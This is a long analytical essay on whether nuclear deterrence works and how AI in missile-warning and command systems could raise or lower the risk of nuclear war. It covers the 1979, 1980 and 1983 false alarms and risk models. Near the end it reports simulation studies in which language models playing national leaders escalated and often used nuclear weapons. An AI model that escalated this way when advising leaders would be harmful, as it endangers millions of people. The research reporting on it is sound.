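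Bell and Miller add that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other. Many are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive. They accept that nuclear weapons may still deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

Military disputes are much more common than wars, so researchers can use them as a surrogate outcome. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh, 2022) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data, paying more attention to the differences between pairs of states, and found that states with nuclear weapons are less likely to be the target of a dispute. This is better evidence for deterrence than the comparison of wars. But disputes have the same weakness as near misses in aviation, because nuclear weapons may also change how often disputes turn into wars and how many people those wars kill.

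### A synthetic India and Pakistan

Most pairs of states, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about, so they are a poor comparison group for nuclear pairs. Bailo and Goldsmith score conflict from 0 to 6, and the average is 0.25 for nuclear pairs and 0.01 for pairs in which neither state has nuclear weapons. This 25-fold difference is more likely to arise because states with dangerous rivals build nuclear weapons than because the weapons cause conflict.

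They use a method called synthetic control. They look for a weighted mixture of other pairs of states whose conflicts followed the same pattern as the real pair's before both of its states had nuclear weapons. They then use the mixture to estimate what would have happened in later years without the weapons. For India and Pakistan, the mixture is 56.5% Egypt and Israel, 32.4% Greece and Turkey, 10.6% Nicaragua and Costa Rica, and a very small share of Chile and Argentina.

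The real and synthetic pairs match reasonably well until 1990, when the researchers say Pakistan acquired a nuclear capability. After that, conflict between India and Pakistan rises well above the synthetic level. China and India show no such rise, and conflict between North Korea and the United States is below the synthetic level, although only four years of data were available. The researchers were testing the "stability-instability paradox", the theory that states start more small conflicts when neither side dares to start a nuclear war, and of the three pairs only India and Pakistan fit it.

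The study provides little evidence about deaths because its scale gives the same fatality score to every conflict that kills at least 1,000 people. The Kargil War therefore scores the same as the India-Pakistan wars of 1965 and 1971, which killed more people. If nuclear weapons replaced a few bloody wars with many small clashes, this measure would show an increase in conflict even though fewer people died.

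### War deaths since 1945

Supporters of nuclear deterrence often cite war deaths as evidence. The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review printed a chart of war deaths as a percentage of world population since 1600, with a steep fall after 1945. Ice, Scouras and Toton (2022), in *Wartime Fatalities in the Nuclear Era*, traced the design to a chart from the 1990s and tried to rebuild both charts from their stated sources, but could not. The 1990s chart did not match its sources for the earlier centuries, and the 2018 chart showed much lower percentages for the twentieth century than its sources gave.

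The layout of the charts also exaggerated the fall. Each bar shows the total deaths in a period divided by the population at roughly one moment, but the early bars cover a century and the later ones much less. If wars killed 0.01% of the population every year, a bar for 100 years would reach 1% and a bar for 20 years only 0.2%.

When Ice and colleagues calculated the percentage for each year, the period after 1945 was much less deadly than the first half of the twentieth century, but similar to long stretches before the First World War and sometimes slightly worse. Death tolls differ widely between the databases they consulted. Ice and colleagues also stress that a count of deaths cannot show how many people would have died if nobody had invented nuclear weapons.

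*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines whether the shortage of large wars between states since 1945 could be luck. It covers 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and defines the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen large wars began up to 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, and five began from 1940 onwards, an average of one every 12.8 years.

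Clauset then simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changes. Each war keeps its real starting date but gets a size drawn at random from those of the 95 wars. His later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), reports a 62% probability that such a history contains a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The recent pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 to become statistically distinguishable from chance. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said that a model with information on who fought, where and why might detect a change sooner.

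The 62% applies to a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. That test suits someone who noticed the peace and then looked for a cause, but the invention of nuclear weapons gives a reason to divide the record near 1945 in advance. Comparing the rates before and after that division gives a risk ratio of 0.48, with a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 1.3. That interval includes both no fall and a fall of about four fifths, although Clauset concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic. None of the five later wars was between two nuclear states, so even a perfect deterrent between such states might hardly affect the world total.

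Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random, a gap of 60 years or more has a probability of 52%. Scaling old death tolls up to today's population shortens the average gap to 35 years and reduces that probability to 18%. The paper concludes that the data are evidence neither for nor against a lasting change. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which has a chapter on the same research, makes the stronger claim that the risk has not been decreasing, but these gaps are not enough to establish that.

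War deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total, so an average over a period without such an event will be far too low. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average size of a major conflict is about twice the historical average, because the worst wars that could happen are probably missing from the record. For the same reason, the low death toll since 1945 is a poor guide to how many deaths we should expect while nuclear weapons exist.

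### Crises are a biased sample

Historians can study the crises in which one state threatened another. But a potential attacker who finds a threat convincing will usually not start a crisis, so most recorded crises arose when deterrence was already in doubt. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal made this objection in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989), in reply to researchers who had judged deterrence largely from its failures.

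Suppose governments seriously consider 200 attacks. The threat of retaliation deters 100 of them before a crisis begins. The other 100 lead to crises, 40 of which end in war. Somebody who studies only the crises will find that deterrence fails 40% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. But counting every quiet dispute as a success is also wrong. If there were another 800 disputes in which nobody considered attacking, including them would reduce the apparent failure rate to 4%.

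Selection can even make a stronger threat look weaker, as James Fearon argued in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002). Suppose a weak state and a strong state each face 100 potential attackers, 20 of them determined and 80 opportunistic. All 100 challenge the weak state, but only the determined ones fight, so 20% of its crises end in war. Only the 20 determined attackers challenge the strong state, and half of them back down. The strong state therefore has a higher share of crises ending in war, 50%, but fewer wars, 10 compared with the weak state's 20.

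Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, tried to correct for two selection effects in data on all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Suh also found that nuclear weapons offer some protection, but the two studies differ on whether it starts before a crisis or only during one.

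Researchers also disagree about which crises to count. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), listed 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which a state tried to protect another from attack, and judged slightly more than half to be successes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined the list in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990) and rejected most of it. In many cases, they saw no good evidence that the supposed attacker had intended to attack or that the defender had tried to prevent it. Huth and Russett defended their choices. Both sides worked from the same history, but they had to infer what governments would otherwise have done.

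There is a similar dispute about Kargil, where India ordered its forces not to cross the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, even when its first operations were failing. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, credits nuclear deterrence, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* argues that this was not a case of deterrence. Bailo and Goldsmith compare two other accounts. One cites India's army chief, who said that political leaders wanted international support. The other holds that world opinion could not have restrained a government facing an angry public and an election, so the main reason must have been Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The army chief's testimony is more direct evidence than this process of elimination, but governments have reasons not to admit that an enemy deterred them.

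The longer record of the same rivalry is ambiguous too. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* says that deterrence has undoubtedly helped to prevent a full-scale war between India and Pakistan since their tests in 1998. But the two countries had gone 27 years without a full-scale war before the tests, about as long as they have since, though both may already have been wary of each other's nuclear programmes for part of that earlier period. India also responded with increasing force across the three crises from 2016 to 2025, so restraint at Kargil may not be a reliable guide to the future.

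### Two explanations of the long peace

*How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) summarises the case, made by theorists such as Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, that nuclear weapons prevent war. They argue that hardly any political goal is worth a nuclear war, so states push their claims up to a point and then back off. Leaders who start a conventional war can hope to win it with bearable losses, but that hope is much harder to sustain when the loser can destroy the winner's cities.

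The history of the Cold War fits this argument. Two world wars had begun within 25 years of each other, yet the United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for four decades without a third. Steward compares the same states before and after they acquired nuclear weapons, and reports that their military disputes escalated to war a third as often afterwards, though other changes since 1945 may explain part of the difference.

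John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers would probably have stayed at peace after 1945 without nuclear weapons. They had just fought a war that killed tens of millions of people, nearly all with conventional weapons, and did not want to repeat it. The two strongest, the United States and the Soviet Union, were also fairly content with their positions. Nuclear weapons made a third world war look even worse, but Mueller thought the prospect of another conventional war was enough to deter them.

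Wilson, in *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that long quiet periods also followed the Thirty Years War and the Napoleonic Wars, which historians explain by exhaustion. He accepts that nuclear arsenals made leaders on both sides more cautious. But he finds no evidence that either superpower ever decided on an attack and then abandoned it because of the other's nuclear weapons. He also says deterrence clearly failed when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 and when Argentina invaded the British-ruled Falkland Islands in 1982, since Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons and their attackers did not.

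These attacks prove that nuclear weapons do not deter every war. They are weaker evidence about wars between great powers, because the attackers wanted limited territory and few people would have expected Britain to use nuclear weapons over the Falklands. Wilson replies that the Israeli case is harder to dismiss, since Arab leaders had denied Israel's right to exist and Israel could have taken any attack as a threat to its survival. That is a good argument against relying on deterrence in general, but it does not settle whether Soviet leaders would have taken more risks in Europe if the United States had not had nuclear weapons.

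Both explanations may be partly right, in which case each factor prevents fewer wars than its supporters claim. Suppose fear of conventional war had already reduced the yearly risk from 1% to 0.3%, and nuclear weapons reduced it further to 0.2%. Nuclear weapons would then prevent a third of the remaining wars. By the arithmetic above, they would save lives on average only if a nuclear war killed less than 1.5 times as many people as a conventional one.

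### Evidence that could separate them

Researchers can measure deterrence when they can vary it, without having to identify the people who were deterred. In *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* (1995), Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd describe a trial at 110 high-crime places in Minneapolis. A randomly chosen half received extra police patrols, and there were 6% to 13% fewer calls about crime there than at the other places.

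Police trials can also check whether offenders move their crimes elsewhere. In *The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment* (2011), Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues estimated that patrols prevented 90 violent crimes in the target areas, but only 53 after allowing for crime that moved to nearby streets. Nuclear deterrence may displace violence in a similar way. The superpowers did not fight each other directly, but they armed opposite sides in Vietnam and other countries, and any deaths this added should be subtracted from the lives saved.

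Researchers cannot assign nuclear weapons to states at random, and only nine states have them. Every large country is affected by these weapons, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. However, the two explanations lead to some different predictions.

If deterrence works, the archives may contain records of a government that decided to attack but gave up for fear of nuclear retaliation. Such a record would be strong evidence for deterrence, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence against it, because leaders who are deterred early never order detailed plans. Suppose there is a 10% chance that historians would have found such a record by now if deterrence had prevented a great-power war, and a 1% chance that they would have found one through misreading or forgery if deterrence had not. Finding one would multiply the odds that deterrence had prevented a war by ten, while finding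 none would reduce those odds by only about 9%.

Deterrence and a general aversion to war should also make different types of war rarer. Deterrence should mainly prevent attacks that threaten a nuclear state's survival, and have less effect on border fighting or wars between other countries. A general aversion to war should reduce large wars between rich states whether or not they have nuclear weapons. To test this, researchers could compare nuclear rivals with non-nuclear rivals of similar wealth, distance and earlier conflict. They could reduce disputes over coding by fixing the definitions in advance and having historians classify each attacker's aims from documents with every reference to nuclear weapons removed.

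Time may also help, because memories of the Second World War fade while the arsenals remain. If those memories prevented war, the risk of a great-power war should be rising now that few people who fought in 1945 are still alive. Another 50 years of peace would count somewhat against that explanation, but even if the risk had risen to 1% a year, there would be a 61% chance of no war in that time.

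## Comparing nuclear warning and command with and without AI

Deterrence is meant to prevent deliberate attacks, but a nuclear war could also start by mistake. A government might misread an event as an attack and fire what it believes is a counterattack. Possible triggers include a training exercise, unusual weather or an equipment fault, as Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, explains. An AI component in a warning system could change the chance of either kind of war, so a comparison has to include both:

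expected deaths per year = (chance of deliberate attack × deaths in that war) + (chance of war by mistake × deaths in that war)

Suppose that without the AI component, the yearly chance of a deliberate attack is 0.20% and the chance of a war by mistake is 0.10%. If either war would kill 100 million people, expected deaths are 300,000 a year. An AI component that halves the chance of war by mistake, to 0.05%, reduces expected deaths by 50,000 a year. But if it also raises the chance of a deliberate attack to 0.25%, expected deaths stay at 300,000 a year.

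The break-even point depends on how many people each kind of war would kill. If a war started by mistake would kill half as many people as a deliberate one, perhaps because leaders would stop on discovering the error, a rise of 0.025 percentage points in deliberate attacks would cancel the benefit.

Incident records would show only the improvement. Suppose the chance of war by mistake halved because serious false alarms fell from two a year to one. Ten years of records would contain about 10 such alarms instead of 20. The extra risk of attack would almost certainly not appear in them, because the chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from 98.0% to 97.5%.

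Incident reports can also make a useful system look harmful. Suppose a more sensitive system convinces an adversary that a surprise attack would fail, which cuts the annual chance of attack from 0.20% to 0.10%. It also gives more false alarms, which raise the annual chance of war by mistake from 0.10% to 0.15%. Expected deaths fall by 50,000 a year, but a government that reads only the incident reports will see more false alarms and may switch the system off.

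### How a warning aid could change each risk

An aid that misses fewer attacks could make an attack less likely, because an adversary could no longer count on surprise. Once missiles were launched, the aid would save few lives, and any retaliation it made possible would add to the deaths. Nearly all of its benefit therefore comes from deterring attacks, which depends on the adversary knowing about the system and believing that it works.

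Lowering a detector's threshold reduces the risk of missing an attack but usually causes more false alarms, because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a launch in infrared satellite data. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, call the balance between sensitivity and irrelevant detections a continuing problem. A better detector can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, which is the main technical argument for using AI.

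Faster analysis could give officers more time to check a warning. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a nearby submarine may leave almost no time to decide. The extra time is lost if the government responds to faster warnings by planning to launch sooner. Automation bias could also make officers less likely to question a wrong warning.

The adversary's reaction to the AI component also affects the risk of war. If it thinks it can deceive the component, it may be more willing to attack. If it fears that similar technology can find its hidden missiles and submarines, it may keep its forces ready to fire at shorter notice, which makes its own mistakes more dangerous. An estimate of the chance of war by mistake therefore has to include both sides' mistakes. Barrett's recommendations, as summarised by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), include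 adjusting American forces so that they pose less of a threat to Russia's ability to retaliate.

### Why nearly every alarm is false

American warnings go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command. In 1980, when a sensor detected something that needed explaining, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

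Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 0.2%, and the system detects 99% of attacks. It would average 0.00198 true alarms and 78 false ones a year, so the chance that any one alarm is real would be about 1 in 39,000. If false alarms were instead as rare as threat assessment conferences, of which there were two in 1979, about 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real.

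AI could greatly improve the odds that an alarm is real and still leave most alarms false. If it removed 999 of every 1,000 false alarms, about 1 in 40 of the remaining alarms would be real.

Some false alarms begin with real missile launches. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands during troop training. A White House memo, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), reports that the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD* reports that the warning centre received data on up to 600 launches a year worldwide. Even if a system misread one launch in 10,000 as an attack, it would give 30 false alarms for every real attack.

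A second sensor helps because it detects missiles differently. Suppose radar would confirm 99% of real attacks but only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. Confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, so the chance that one of the 78 alarms is real rises from 1 in 39,000 to about 1 in 40. This calculation requires the sensors to fail independently. An AI component that combined their data could undermine that independence, because one error in the component would affect both.

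An alarm is also more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of attack during a particular month is 10%, and false alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference still occur twice a year, about 37% of such alarms that month will be real. Officers would be right to take these alarms more seriously, but most would still be false.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Software that simulated an attack had entered the live warning system during a test. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft.

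The satellites and radars had detected nothing. Officers identified the threat as false in less than six minutes, according to a declassified account published by the National Security Archive. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to state that it was confident no attack was under way.

The 1980 alarms came from a communications fault. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what happened on 3 June from several official accounts, which differ on some details:

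| Time (a.m.) | On the displays | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, sees 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | Its staff call NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | Bomber crews start their engines |
| 2:29 | Strategic Air Command's display has cleared | Crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command sees 2,020 land-based missiles | |
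| 2:37 | The Pentagon sees 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a display conference |
| 2:49 | | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | | The conference ends, and the bomber alert a minute later |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The senators write that the duty officer called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that this explanation is too generous, because NORAD had already judged the information false at 2:40.

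Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the display conference ended.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people caught the machine's error and did nothing irrevocable. The 2023 reconstruction casts more doubt on human control, because officers kept following procedures after they had good reason to stop. Both conclusions can be true, since the United States was not close to launching that night, but a crisis could have made the same officers slower to dismiss the warning.

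NORAD then changed the format of the test message and added a display of what it was sending to the other posts. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer was told to compare NORAD's warning with the sensor data before alerting the bombers. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that NORAD had also built a separate facility for testing software after the 1979 alarm. GAO later put the cost of fixing the chip and the testing problems at more than $16 million.

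The 1983 alarm occurred on the Soviet side at a time of high tension. A speech published by the National Security Archive (2018) shows that the KGB's main objective since 1981 had been not to miss preparations for a Western nuclear strike. A new satellite warning system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, breached his instructions by dismissing the warning as a false alarm (BBC, *Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). He apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual (Physics Today).

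It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. He could not launch missiles himself, and the Soviet leaders might have waited for radar confirmation or dismissed the warning too. To use invented figures, if there was a 50% chance that his superiors would have believed a report of an attack, and a 10% chance that the leaders would then have launched, the chance that he prevented a war was 5%. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities. The account also relies largely on what Petrov said years later, whereas declassified documents record the American alarms in detail.

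A better AI detector would probably have prevented only the 1983 alarm, which investigators attributed to sunlight reflecting off clouds. But its developers would have needed examples of such reflections, and the satellite system had been in service for less than a year. The 1980 fault occurred after the computers had analysed the sensor data, so better analysis would have made no difference. The 1979 test data imitated an attack, so an AI component that received them would probably have reported one.

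AI might also have made the 1980 fault harder to recognise. The fault was apparent partly because the numbers made no sense, and a system that turned them into a single plausible assessment could have hidden this clue. According to the 2023 reconstruction, calling NORAD might not have helped either if its officers did not know how the AI had produced its assessment.

### Modelling war by mistake

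Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They use a fault tree, as engineers do for reactors. In the model, a false alarm leads to war only if officers pass it up to the national leader and the leader then orders a launch. They run the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a value for every uncertain input from a set range.

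| Yearly chance of war by mistake | Mean | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| If leaders might launch at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| If leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are wide partly because there is almost no evidence about how leaders would respond to a warning. For calm periods, the researchers had one case, from 1995, when Russia's warning system mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. The researchers started by treating every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updating on that case gave an average of one in three. They had no cases for crises, so they kept the starting assumption.

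A one in three chance of launching on an ordinary day seems far too high. The researchers acknowledge their method probably overestimates some inputs, but also warn that the model leaves out many ways the system could fail.

The model also uses old American false-alarm rates, from 1977 to 1983, when there were 43 to 255 display conferences a year, and assumes that Russia's system works in much the same way. The researchers checked their result against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no such war occurred. That record is evidence against rates above 8% a year, but it does little to help distinguish between lower rates, and neither does the longer peace since 1945.

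The model is more useful for showing how time pressure affects risk. If officers take an average of y minutes to explain an alarm, and the leader must decide within w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y). *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. In a crisis, an American president would have about 20 minutes to respond to land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes to respond to submarine-launched ones. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained would then be 0.3% for land-based missiles and 40% for submarine-launched ones.

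An AI component that halved the time needed to explain an alarm would reduce the 40% to 16%. If commanders then halved the time they allowed for the decision, the figure would return to 40%.

A crisis also reduces the sensor evidence needed to believe a warning. The appendix quotes the analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave intelligence about the likelihood of an attack the same weight as satellites or radar, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. When tensions were high, a single faulty sensor could therefore be enough to create high confidence in a false warning.

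The researchers used the model to test two changes that need no AI. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both lowered their alert level half the time without the other knowing when, it would fall to 0.5%. An AI component that halved the risk would reduce it less than moving the submarines would. But the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute notes that before recommending either change, analysts would need to assess its effect on other risks, including intentional nuclear war. Analysts would need to do the same before recommending an AI component.

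### AI in nuclear command

Governments publish little about AI in their nuclear systems, but several have promised to keep people in control. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These political statements include no means of verification, and Russia was not part of the 2024 statement.

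Even when humans make the decisions, AI can supply the information they rely on. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. The handling of the June 1980 false alarms would have complied with such a rule, because people made every decision that night. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than whether the technology is older or uses AI.

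In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND report based on expert workshops, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn conclude that AI's effect on this risk may depend as much on what adversaries believe AI can do as on what it can actually do. Testing an AI component's accuracy would not measure the effect of those beliefs.

Some researchers have had language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which one model controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

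These results are a good reason not to let a language model command nuclear forces, but they are weak evidence about an aid that advises a person. A model may also behave differently in real use than in a scenario it recognises as a game. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. A test of a decision aid would instead compare expert teams with the aid to expert teams without it.

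Expert forecasts are too uncertain to detect an effect of the size in the opening example. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median was 5% among nuclear experts and 1% among people with a record of accurate forecasting, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year over 21 years. These annual figures differ by about 0.19 percentage points, nearly four times the 0.05-point change that the AI component makes to each risk in the example.

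### From measurements to a range

Engineers can measure false alarms by replaying archived sensor data through the old and new systems. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences about possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980. If an AI component correctly dismissed all 147 events, the rule of three would put its false-alarm rate below about 2% of such events. At 78 events a year, that allows up to 1.6 false alarms a year. Showing that the component raises fewer than one false alarm every ten years would take about 2,340 events, or 30 years of data, with no false alarms.

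Missed attacks are harder to measure, because no recordings of a large nuclear attack exist. Engineers can use recordings of test launches and simulated attacks, but a real attacker might do something they have not simulated.

Exercises can measure how officers respond to a warning. Researchers could give crews a false warning, with or without the AI component's assessment, and count how many escalate it. Detecting a drop from 20% without the component to 10% with it would take about 200 crews in each group. As with reactor crews, some crews with the component should receive a wrong assessment. However, no exercise can reproduce a president's decision in a real crisis.

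Experts have to estimate the rest, including whether a leader would launch, how an adversary would react and how many people each kind of war would kill. They should estimate each separately, because a single estimate of "the effect of AI on nuclear risk" hides where they disagree. Analysts can then calculate the break-even point for different starting risks. The table assumes that the AI component halves the chance of war by mistake and that either kind of war would kill 100 million people.

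| Yearly chance of war by mistake without AI | Expected deaths prevented per year, if attacks stay as likely | Rise in the chance of attack that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 10,000 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 0.10% | 50,000 | 0.05 percentage points |
| 0.9% | 450,000 | 0.45 percentage points |
| 7% | 3.5 million | 3.5 percentage points |

The first and last rows are the ends of Barrett and colleagues' 90% interval, and 0.9% is their median. Suppose experts believe that the AI component would change the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by anything from a fall of 0.02 percentage points to a rise of 0.10. If the chance of war by mistake is now 0.9% or higher, the component reduces expected deaths across that whole range. If that chance is 0.10%, the effect ranges from 70,000 fewer expected deaths a year to 50,000 more, and the component breaks even if the chance of a deliberate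 attack rises by 0.05 percentage points. Experts who agree completely about the AI component could therefore disagree about whether to install it if they disagree about how dangerous the present system is.
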